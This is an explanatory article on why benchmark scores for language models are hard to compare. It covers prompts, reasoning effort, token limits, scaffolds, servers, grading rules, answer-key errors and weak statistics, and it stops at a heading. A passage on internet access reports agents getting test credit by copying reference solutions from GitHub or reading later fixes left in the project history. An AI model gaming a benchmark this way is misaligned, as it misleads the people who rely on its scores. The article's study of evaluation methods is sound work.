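# Why language-model benchmark scores are hard to compare: missing standards, annotation errors and weak statistics

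## What a benchmark score is and what a fair comparison needs

A language-model benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. An item is one question or task, such as a multiple-choice question about contract law, a software bug to fix, or a paragraph from which the model has to extract names and dates. The scoring rule turns the model's answers into a number, which people compare with other models' scores. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 studies on the shortcomings of benchmarks, traces the word to land surveying, where a mark cut into a surface served as the reference point for measuring heights.

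Many people act on these comparisons. Developers run benchmarks while building a model to see whether a change has helped, and they advertise the results at release. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on a single test, ARC-AGI. Buyers use benchmark results too, and NIST, the US standards institute, lists procurers among the intended users of the better statistics it has developed for them. Regulators have also begun to depend on benchmarks. Under the EU's AI Act, benchmarks will help to show whether high-risk systems are accurate and robust enough, and which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk.

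Developers, buyers and regulators may want different things from a model, but they often compare the same two benchmark scores and would like to conclude that the higher-scoring model is better. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on how the scores were produced.

### From an item to a score

A benchmark item might read, "A train leaves at 14:40 and the journey takes 95 minutes. When does it arrive? (A) 15:35 (B) 16:05 (C) 16:15 (D) 16:35."

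Benchmark makers write test questions themselves, pay others to write them, collect them from exams and websites, or generate them with a program, and they usually discard some. These choices determine what the score measures. A test full of timetable questions measures arithmetic with hours and minutes, so a high score on it is poor evidence that a model knows chemistry.

Next, the item needs a gold label, the reference answer used to mark a model's answer. A benchmark's gold labels together form its answer key. Here the label is C, because 95 minutes after 14:40 is 16:15. A person may have worked out the label, a program may have computed it, or it may have come with the exam that the question was taken from. The later steps use the label without checking it, so if the key lists D by mistake, D counts as right.

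Software called a harness then sends the item to the model, collects the answer and scores it. Whoever sets up the harness has to decide many things that the item leaves open, such as what instruction comes before the question, whether the model sees a few solved examples first, and whether it may reason at length before it answers. For the train item, the harness might send a one-line instruction, the question, the four options and a closing line with the word "Answer:".

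The harness also needs a rule for turning the response into a score. One common rule ignores any written answer and compares the probabilities the model assigns to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token (a word or piece of a word). The letter with the highest probability counts as the model's choice. Under another common rule, the model writes freely and the harness searches the text for a phrase such as "The correct answer is (C)". If C is correct and reads "4:15", a response with that phrase earns 1 point, but a strict rule gives 0 to a response that ends with "so the train gets in at a quarter past four". Epoch AI, a research organization that runs its own evaluations, warns that badly formatted answers can push a model's score below what random guessing would give.

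Last, the harness averages the marks. When each item earns either 1 or 0, the average is the accuracy:

accuracy = items answered correctly ÷ all items

Suppose the train item is one of 200 and model X answers 150 of them correctly. Its accuracy is 150 ÷ 200, or 75%. Model Y answers 154 correctly and scores 77%. With four options per item, blind guessing would score about 25%, so a score of 30% is only about 5 points better than guessing.

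### Precision, recall and F1

Accuracy suits items that have exactly one answer to mark, so it is a poor fit for knowledge extraction, which turns text into structured facts such as named entities, the relations between them, and events. From the sentence "Tim Berners-Lee founded the World Wide Web Consortium in 1994", a model should return two entities, Tim Berners-Lee (a person) and World Wide Web Consortium (an organization), and one relation, *founded*, from the person to the organization. Some benchmarks would also require the event, a founding dated 1994.

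The gold label for a text like this is a list. A model can return too few facts, too many, or the right number with some of them wrong, and a single percentage of correct answers would not show which of these happened. Researchers therefore measure both the share of the model's facts that are on the list and the share of the list that the model found. If human annotators listed 10 facts in a document and the model returns 8, of which 6 are on the list, the first share is 6/8 and the second is 6/10.

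- Precision is the share of outputs that are right: 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75.
- Recall is the share of gold facts that the model found: 6 ÷ 10 = 0.60.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 ÷ (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It stays close to the lower of the two, so it is hard to get a good F1 by doing well on only one. A model that returned just one of ten expected facts, and made no errors, would have a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1. The ordinary average is 0.55, while the F1 is 0.18.

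F1 loses information, though. A model with a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.75 also has an F1 of 0.67. It finds more of the facts than the model in the example, but a larger share of its outputs are wrong. The difference may matter a good deal to someone filling a database that nobody will check by hand.

### Three tests that serve as examples

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students gathered the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing exam (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*). The test set has 14,079 questions, and the rest are solved examples for the prompt and a set for tuning. These parts add up to 15,904, four short of the stated total. The evaluation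 code took the most probable letter as the model's answer. In 2020 the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at roughly 89.8%.

GPQA-Diamond is far smaller, with 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Domain experts wrote the questions so that a web search would not be enough to answer them. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from a company that tests models, defines the "diamond" questions as those that expert validators answered correctly and that at most one non-expert in three got right. The human score used for comparison is a little uncertain, because Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the documentation for a public collection of evaluation code, gives expert accuracy as 65% in one place and 69.7% in another.

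SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software repair tasks selected from a larger benchmark, *SWE-bench* (2023). *SWE-bench* drew 2,294 problems from the records of 12 open-source Python projects, and the best model at the time solved 1.96% of them. Some of the tasks turned out to be unclear or impossible, so OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of them, with three developers reviewing each task. OpenAI built the 500-task set from those that passed (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024).

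In each task the model receives a description of the problem and the project's code, and it edits the files. The harness then runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. The first group failed before human programmers fixed the problem and must pass after the model's edit. The second group passed both before and after the human fix and must still pass, which checks that the edit has broken nothing else. The model gets credit only if every test passes, so the tests serve as the answer key, as the letter C did for the train question. Unlike the train question, a repair takes many steps. The model works inside a scaffold, the software that provides the tools, prompts and control loop it needs to act as an agent, so the score reflects the scaffold as well as the model.

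These three tests are good examples because people have run and examined them so much, but they are now less useful for ranking the best models. Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), reports that leading models score at or above the human baseline on MMLU. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on GPQA-Diamond. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 97% on SWE-bench Verified in September 2026. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when scores cluster near the top, and Vals AI has stopped running GPQA-Diamond and SWE-bench Verified on new models because both are saturated.

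### When the higher score belongs to the better model

Model Y beat model X by 77% to 75% on the invented test. To conclude that Y is better at questions of this kind, one needs three conditions to hold:

1. Both models were tested and marked in the same way.
2. The gold labels are right.
3. The gap is larger than chance would produce.

Meeting one condition does not make up for missing another. For example, adding thousands of items reduces the effect of chance, but it does not fix a faulty answer key or a prompt that favors one model.

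Published scores often come from models that were not tested in the same way. On the same 198 GPQA-Diamond questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 65.2% in results from Inspect Evals and 86.6% in results from Vals AI, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 71.7% and 81.6%. Claude therefore leads by more than six points in the first set of results and trails by five in the second. The two testers used different prompts and probably also allowed the models different amounts of reasoning, since Vals AI ran Claude in its "thinking" mode. Each set of results may be a reasonable record of its own set-up, but someone who compares GPT-5.1's score from one with Claude's from the other learns very little.

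The set of items can differ too. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489, while Epoch AI uses 484, mostly because some tasks would not run reliably on each organization's machines. This difference seems harmless, since Epoch AI calculates that leaving out its 16 tasks would move GPT-5 Mini's score by a tenth of a point, but a reader could not have known that in advance. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), which draws on three years of work by the developers of a popular harness, lists sensitivity to set-up and the difficulty of proper comparison among the field's continuing problems. Stanford HAI reaches a similar judgement about the newest models, whose developers disclose less and often use their own prompting techniques.

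The condition on gold labels matters because errors in the key can affect models differently. Suppose again that the key to the train item holds D. Model X works out 16:15, answers C and loses a point it should have received. Model Y misreads 95 minutes as 115, answers D and gains a point it should not have received. Correcting the key would give X one more point and Y one fewer, so two such items would account for the whole gap between 75% and 77%. A gold label can also be missing, as when annotators overlook a fact that the model correctly extracts, or it can be only one of several defensible answers. Careful screening does not remove all such errors. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it abandoned its own benchmark because some tests reject correct repairs and because models had seen some of the solutions in training.

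The gap could also be due to chance. The 200 items are a sample of all possible timetable questions, and a different 200 could have favored the other model. Suppose X and Y were both right or both wrong on 176 items, Y alone was right on 14, and X alone was right on 10. Only those last 24 items separate the models. If the models were equally good, each of the 24 would be like a fair coin toss, and 24 tosses split 14 to 10, or more unevenly, more than half the time. A two-point gap on a test of this size is very weak evidence that Y is better.

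Gaps at the top of real leaderboards are often smaller still. On Vals AI's final GPQA-Diamond list, the first model has 95.45% and the second 95.20%. One question out of 198 is worth about half a percentage point, so the leader is ahead by about half a question. A standard error, which gives the typical size of such chance variation, would show why readers shouldn't make much of that lead. Many benchmarks come without one, and the audits that Stanford HAI cites found that widely used tests often lacked any report of statistical significance.

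## How the way a test is run changes the score

Most of the 21-point gap between GPT-5.1's two scores on GPQA-Diamond must come from how the two testers ran the test. Before marking any answers, a tester chooses the wording of the prompt, how long the model may reason, which tools it can use and whose computers it runs on.

In a newsletter post, Epoch AI sorts these choices into two groups. Benchmark set-up covers the prompt, the sampling settings, the scaffold, the machine and the scoring. Model access covers everything between the tester's computer and the model, which most testers reach over the internet through a company that runs it. Epoch AI concludes that the scaffold matters most in the set-up and that the company running the model matters most in access. Many of the other choices have small effects, but these can add up to a large difference in the published score.

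### Prompt wording and worked examples

GPQA-Diamond is one of the simplest benchmarks to run, but Epoch AI compared four harnesses and found that each sends the model different text.

| Harness | Asks for step-by-step reasoning | Form of answer it asks for | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | Yes | None | 0.0 |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Yes | A last line with "Answer:" and the letter | 0.5 |
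| OpenAI's gpt-oss code | No | The letter of the chosen option | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | No | A last line with "Answer:" and the letter | 0.5 |

They also differ in the system message, a standing instruction that comes before the question. Openbench always sends "You are a helpful assistant", simple-evals varies the message by model, and the other two send none.

Epoch AI then ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and temperatures, and its average score ranged from 74% to 80%. Six points is about 12 of the test's 198 questions, and repeated runs with a single set-up varied by about as much, so the spread was not statistically significant. The prompts may still have changed the score by a point or two, but the test has too few questions to show it. Epoch AI also found that developers' published GPQA-Diamond scores match those from independent runs. Even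 sizeable changes in wording therefore seem to make little difference to a modern reasoning model's score on a simple test, and the gap between GPT-5.1's two scores probably has more to do with reasoning settings.

Wording mattered more for earlier models. Sclar and colleagues showed in 2023 that open models could be highly sensitive to the formatting of a prompt with worked examples, even when its meaning stayed the same. According to *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026), they argued that a score from a single format can misrepresent a model. In *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024), Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues found that changing the order of the answer options, or the method of selecting the model's answer, on tests such as MMLU moved some models by up to eight places in the ranking.

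Mizrahi and colleagues found in 2024 that paraphrasing the instructions could also change both scores and rankings. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), Aali, Mohsin and colleagues tested six models on seven benchmarks with five ways of prompting. Their baseline was a fixed prompt from HELM, a public evaluation framework, that did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. Adding that request to a similarly plain prompt raised average accuracy from 61.4% to 66.2%. Programs that searched for better instructions and worked examples raised it only to 66.3%, so worked examples added almost nothing once the prompt asked for reasoning.

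Giving each model its best prompt raised some scores much more than others and changed the ranking on five of the seven benchmarks. On MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations, OpenAI's o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 34.0% to 21.0% with the baseline prompt. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the two roughly tied, with Claude at 35.3% and o3 Mini at 34.2%. O3 Mini had little to gain from this request because it is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem before it answers. Using the same baseline prompt for both models therefore put only Claude at a disadvantage.

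Newer models usually reason by default, which may be why wording now affects them less. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test under three prompts. The first was the plain question, the second added instructions to act as an expert instructor and follow a set method, and the third required only a single letter as the answer. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and none of the eight models' scores differed significantly between prompts. Scores as high as GPT-5's leave little room for a prompt to matter, but two small models that scored around 60% showed no significant difference either.

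Prompts still matter on some tests. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reproduced four benchmarks (MMLU, ScienceQA, SceMQA and MatSciBench) and found that prompt design moved accuracy by 5 to 9 points. The changes went in opposite directions on different types of task, so a prompt that helps on one benchmark may not help on another.

Worked examples can also widen the gap between two models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models under four scaffolds on τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves a simulated customer. The scaffold that supplied worked examples tripled the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The evidence is weak because each pairing of model and scaffold had only 15 tasks, and an identical rerun of Sonnet under one scaffold moved its score from 0.733 to 0.867.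 Worked examples can also reveal answers, as other researchers found that τ-bench's official examples overlap with its test set, apparently in the airline tasks.

### Temperature, reasoning effort and token limits

The higher the temperature, the more often a model picks a token other than the most probable one; at 0 it never does. Epoch AI could not distinguish any effect of temperature on gpt-oss from chance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, reports that across 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Much of that variation remained at temperature 0, so setting the temperature to 0 does not make a test repeatable.

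Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model works through before it answers, and it can have a far larger effect. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, ran two models on 161 tasks at three levels of effort:

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 57.8% | 32.3% | 25.5 points |
| Medium | 61.5% | 34.2% | 27.3 points |
| High | 60.2% | 55.9% | 4.3 points |

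GPT-5.4 leads in every row, but the size of its lead depends on the effort setting, even when both models use the same one. A tester would report a very large lead at low effort and a small one at high effort. The effect of switching reasoning off also depends on the test. When Ku switched it off for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, scores fell by at most 8 points, mostly on the logical reasoning questions.

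A token limit caps how much a model may read and write during a task. A model that reaches the cap is scored on whatever it has produced, so it may fail only because it ran out of tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a UK AI Security Institute study, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the usual limits and measured the average gain for six models. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions from many fields, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, testers already allow up to about 16 million tokens, and raising the limit to 30 million added only 0.3 points.

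The two large gains call for caution. The FrontierMath figure comes from 12 problems, and the gains varied a lot between models. The study also let models submit multiple answers and gave credit if any was right. In half of the runs, the model learned after each submission whether its answer was correct, which rarely happens in real use. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Still, newer models usually made better use of a large budget than older ones, so a low limit for all models can hide some of the progress between generations.

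Other tests have found much smaller effects. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that most of the settings it varied had no substantial effect on agents' success rates, and that doubling a limit of 2.5 million tokens changed very little. A limit seems to matter mainly when models reach it.

### Tools and scaffolds

Some questions require calculations that a model can do with a program if it has access to one. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* found that o4-mini scored 74% on MatSciBench, a test of materials science, with tools and 38% without them. A table that compared one model's score with tools to another's without them would mostly reflect the difference in tools.

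Agents get their tools from the scaffold, and some scaffolds offer more than others. Mini-swe-agent gives a model only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. OpenCode adds tools for reading, searching and editing files and has no such time limit. According to Epoch AI, switching scaffold changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from Moonshot AI.

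Public leaderboards show even wider ranges. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard for models that appeared with at least two scaffolds. The median difference between a model's best and worst scaffold was 15.6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, a range of 29.8 points, while the top thirty entries on the leaderboard spanned only 8.8. These ranges probably overstate the scaffold's effect, because different teams submitted the entries at different times and put in different amounts of work. Even repeat entries with the same model and scaffold differed by a median of 5.4 points.

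Liu and colleagues also found that the best scaffold depended on the model. Two scaffolds, Agentless and one from the company EPAM, ranked in one order with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and in the opposite order with GPT-4o. Subtracting a fixed amount for each scaffold therefore can't turn the leaderboard into a ranking of models.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found smaller effects in a controlled experiment on newer models. The experiment ran three open models under three scaffolds on the same 642 tasks. The difference between the best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks under every scaffold, so their scores had little room to vary. Inkling is weaker, and its result fits Epoch AI's observation that scaffolds matter most for weaker models. Although Kimi K3's score varied little,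 it used 1.3 million tokens per solved task under one scaffold and 2.6 million under another.

A model can also get the same score in two setups while solving different tasks. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with each of two scaffolds on CORE-Bench, a set of tasks about reproducing published research, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, asked how well a ranking of models would hold up if someone changed the scaffolds and tasks. They analyzed almost 30,000 agent runs from nine benchmarks, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. Their measure, reliability, runs from 0 to 1. It gives the share of the variation relevant to a ranking that comes from lasting differences between models. For a test with *t* tasks and *s* scaffolds, in simplified notation:

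reliability = M ÷ (M + T/t + S/s + E/(t × s))

M is the variance (a measure of spread) that comes from lasting differences between models. T is the variance that arises because some models suit particular tasks, S is the variance that arises because some suit particular scaffolds, and E is the remaining variance. Adding tasks shrinks T/t and E/(t × s) but not S/s. If M and S were both 1 and the test used two scaffolds, reliability could not exceed 1 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67, however many tasks the test had.

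Across the nine benchmarks, reliability for ranking models ran from 0.148 to 0.841, and adding unlimited similar tasks would have raised it by at most 0.10. Reliability for ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold ran from 0.935 to 0.994. The estimates for models are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, but they suggest that a leaderboard can rank complete agents well even when it ranks the models inside them poorly.

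### The machine an agent works on

An agent also needs a computer, usually a container (an isolated software environment) with a set amount of memory, processing power and time. Epoch AI judges that the environment typically has little effect unless it is broken or lets the agent cheat. Anthropic found a moderate effect when it ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with six allocations of computing resources. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a 6-point gap between the scores with the most and the least generous allocations, which is often larger than the gap between the top models. According to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), a summary of the same experiments, raising resources to about three times the specification mainly prevented failures unrelated to the model, while raising them further helped agents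 solve problems they could not solve before.

In version 4.0, the developers of Terminal-Bench set limits high enough that they should no longer affect the score, including a time limit of eight hours for every task. They also raise the main version number whenever a change to the tasks or resources requires rerunning models. Epoch AI's scores on SWE-bench Verified rose significantly after it upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026. It reran key models and left the older results out of its default chart.

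Internet access can change what a coding test measures, because fixes to public software are often online. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied reference solutions from GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, on 351 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it solved. When they blocked the site, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The solution may also be inside the container the model works in. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes how IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench by reading later fixes in a project history that the testers had apparently left in place.

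### The company serving the model

Anyone may run an open model, so many companies sell access to the same one, and their versions do not always perform equally well. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis tested gpt-oss-120b through several companies on AIME 2025, a US mathematics competition, with 32 runs for each company. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports median scores of 93.3% for six companies, 86.7% for Groq, 83.3% for Amazon, 80.0% for Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% for CompactifAI, which sells compressed models.

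Azure's score was low because its servers ran an old version of the serving software that ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so requests for high effort ran at medium. Microsoft fixed this, and by August 20 Azure had reached 93.3%. A buyer who had compared gpt-oss on Azure with a rival model a week earlier would have blamed the model for Microsoft's error.

Epoch AI found similar problems when it ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different companies. GLM-4.6 scored about 80% through some services and less than 40% through others, according to The Decoder's account of the results. The faults included the following:

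- Some companies refused requests because too many had arrived in a short time (a rate-limit error).
- Some returned empty answers, or cut answers off before they reached the token limit.
- Some had lower token limits than they advertised. Others openly set limits too low for the test, since gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens on GPQA-Diamond, and Epoch AI dropped them.
- Amazon's service did not get the correct reasoning-effort setting from OpenRouter, a go-between that passes requests to many companies, so gpt-oss scored the same at all three levels.

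Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. This makes the differences larger than they would be in a careful evaluation. Epoch AI normally resolves such errors before publishing scores on its own leaderboard. The faults were worse for the newer GLM-4.6 than for established models such as Qwen3, which is a problem because people most want scores for newly released models.

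The interface through which a tester sends requests can also change the score. OpenAI reports that its Responses interface improves results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 3% over Chat Completions, the format that most services accept. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and Chat Completions.

### Identical conditions or the best conditions for each model

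A tester can give every model identical conditions or give each model the conditions in which it does best, and the choice can change which model scores higher. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), ran all models in the same plain scaffold, Terminus 2. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 50.5%. The developers' own figures reverse the order, with 53.4% for Claude and 57.7% for GPT-5.4. When CAIS ran GPT-5.4 in Codex, OpenAI's agent software, it scored 54.7%, so the scaffold explains much of the gap between CAIS's original score for GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's, but not all of it.

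Identical conditions are useful because they remove score differences that have nothing to do with the model. Without them, a developer with more engineers can tune its scaffold to the benchmark and present the result as a better model. Epoch AI warns of this risk and considers a standard scaffold such as mini-swe-agent usually good enough for comparing models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that six leading models were within 4.9 points of each other on SWE-Bench Pro under one standard scaffold, while changing the scaffold moved Grok 4's score by 14 to 16 points on SWE-bench Verified. A standard set-up is also easier for others to reproduce. Similarly, McFadyen and colleagues want testers to compare generations of models at the same token budgets, across a wide range of budgets.

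The case for testing each model under its best conditions is that identical conditions can favor some models over others. HELM's prompt favored the model that reasoned without being asked, and a plain command line may suit one model better than another. CAIS found that GPT models consistently did better in Codex than in Terminus 2, with gaps of 4% for GPT-5.4 and as much as 25% for GPT-5. People who use these models for programming often use them in the developer's software, so a score from a bare scaffold may poorly predict the performance they will get. Someone who wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous also needs its best performance, since a poor set-up could lower the score and make the model look safer than it is.

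The best test conditions are hard to find. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked prompt often changed when the evaluation conditions changed, especially on small budgets. A tester who tries twenty prompts on one model and three on another, and keeps the highest score for each, gives the first model more chances at a lucky result. Choosing the prompts on separate questions, as Aali and colleagues did, reduces this problem, but the first model still gets more tuning.

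The right policy depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company choosing between two finished coding agents should test each one in the software it will use, and can treat the scaffold as part of the product. Showing that one model is better than another requires identical conditions, and preferably several sets of them, so Hardy and colleagues recommend running the same models under more than one scaffold. If they have the money, testers can publish both kinds of result. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, a test of questions about large codebases, lists GPT-5.4 at 40.8% in Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 at 33.3% in Anthropic's Claude Code. When both run in mini-swe-agent, they score 36.3% and 30.0%. GPT-5.4 scores higher both ways, although the leaderboard gives the two models the same rank when each runs in its developer's own scaffold.

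## How answers are graded, from multiple choice to knowledge extraction

Two testers who use the same prompt, token limit and scaffold can still publish different scores if they grade the same responses differently. Grading looks trivial for multiple-choice questions but gets harder as answers get longer. In knowledge extraction, the choice of grading rule can change a score from 50% to 100%.

### Three ways to mark a multiple-choice answer

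Suppose a model is given the train question, which ends with "Answer:" and whose correct answer is C (16:15). For the next token, the model assigns a probability of 40% to "The", 20% to "C", 15% to "B", and 5% each to "A" and "D". Other tokens share the remaining 15%.

A harness that compares only the probabilities of the four letters picks C and awards a point. A harness that takes the most probable token in the whole vocabulary gets "The", which is not one of the letters, and awards nothing. A third harness lets the model finish its sentence, "The train gets in at 16:15", and then searches that text for an answer. It awards nothing if it looks only for a letter, and a point if it also accepts the wording of an option.

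Some harnesses instead compare the probabilities of whole answers, such as "C. 16:15". The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it. Harnesses usually add logarithms, which gives the same order:

log P(answer) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2) + … + log P(last token)

Every extra token lowers the total, or at best leaves it unchanged, so this rule tends to favor short answers. Some harnesses correct for that by dividing the total by the number of tokens, which can change the model's choice. Suppose one answer has two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and another has five tokens with a probability of 0.7 each. The first has the higher total probability, 0.25 against 0.17, but the second has the higher probability per token.

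These differences caused a public dispute in 2023. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran a leaderboard on which Meta's LLaMA scored much lower on MMLU than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the evaluation code. Meta had adapted the code of MMLU's creators, which compares the four letters. The leaderboard used EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, which at that time compared whole answers. HELM, the Stanford framework, used a third rule, under which the model had to produce the right letter as its next token. Hugging Face ran eight models through all three, including these six:

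| Model | Letter probabilities (original code) | Generated letter (HELM) | Whole-answer probabilities (lm-evaluation-harness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

LLaMA-65B led Falcon-40B by almost 8 points under the original code but trailed it by about 4 under whole-answer scoring. Whole-answer scoring also narrowed the spread between models. The strongest lost 15 points, while the weakest, which had scored close to chance on letters, gained 7 to 10. A weak model can probably rank answers by plausibility before it can reliably match them to their letters, so the two rules may measure somewhat different skills.

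The prompts also differed slightly. For instance, the original code and HELM named the subject of the questions, while lm-evaluation-harness did not. The table therefore does not isolate the effect of scoring. Scoring probably still explains most of the gap, because the original code and HELM used slightly different prompts from each other, and their scores never differed by more than 2.4 points.

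Hugging Face worried that comparing only the four letters might help weak models too much, because it rules out every other response. The scores show little sign of this, perhaps because each prompt contained five solved examples, which showed the model that it should answer with a letter. EleutherAI's volunteers changed their code to match the original, and Hugging Face reran the leaderboard. A year later, MMLU scores from different sources were still hard to compare, so Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) introduced a separate leaderboard with standardized prompts and published every raw prompt and prediction.

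Probability scoring has become less useful since then. Companies that sell access to closed models do not always reveal token probabilities, and a reasoning model gives its answer only after writing a long text. The four GPQA-Diamond harnesses that Epoch AI compared all extract the answer letter from the model's text.

### One model in three harnesses

Harnesses still produce different scores under the same nominal settings. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) ran the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct through lm-evaluation-harness, HELM and Inspect AI, a package from the UK AI Security Institute. Each run used 300 questions, no worked examples and a temperature of 0. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the model scored 46.0% in lm-evaluation-harness, 61.7% in HELM and 67.7% in Inspect, a span of 21.7 points. On BBQ, a test of social bias that lm-evaluation-harness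 did not include, the model scored 91.0% in HELM and 68.3% in Inspect, a gap of 22.7 points.

Li and colleagues reject the conclusion that switching harnesses changes the score by about 22 points, because several things changed at once. On TruthfulQA, lm-evaluation-harness compared the probabilities of the full answers, Inspect compared the probabilities of the letters, and HELM ranked strings of joined text in its own format. The harnesses also wrapped the questions in different standard text, and each drew its own 300 questions, which may have differed. Measuring how many points each difference contributed would require rewriting the test inside all three packages. The result does show that a list of settings such as "temperature 0, no examples" isn't enough for someone else to reproduce a score.

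A second experiment in the same paper comes closer to isolating the effect of the scoring method. Li and colleagues built their own harness and tested three open models, Qwen, Mistral and Yi, on fixed sets of questions. They varied the prompt, the temperature, the number of worked examples and the scoring method. The harness either compared the probabilities of the candidate answers or extracted an answer from generated text. Changing only the scoring method changed Qwen's score on TruthfulQA by as much as 46.8 points.

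The ranking also changed. With a minimal prompt, temperature 0 and no examples, Yi ranked first, Mistral second and Qwen third on text answers, while Mistral ranked first, Qwen second and Yi third on probability scoring.

To measure how often this happens, Li and colleagues took each pair of models and counted the set-ups in which each one led:

minority share = smaller of the two counts ÷ number of set-ups

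The minority share is 0 if the same model never loses and 50% if each model wins half the time. On TruthfulQA, probability scoring alone gave the same ranking in all 12 set-ups, so the minority share was 0 for every pair. The highest share was 36% for text answers alone and 48% for both methods together, so for at least one pair the winner depended almost entirely on the set-up. On ToxiGen, which tests the handling of hateful text, and XSTest, which tests for needless refusals, mixing the methods did not raise the highest share above the 36% for text answers alone, so the instability there has other causes.

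These models are small and date from 2024, and the harness ran them compressed to fit on a consumer graphics card. The problem persisted in larger versions. Across two prompts and both scoring methods, Qwen's scores on TruthfulQA spanned 49 points for the small version and 63 for one over four times its size. On ToxiGen, the span fell from 22 points for the small version to 4 for the larger one.

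### Marking free text

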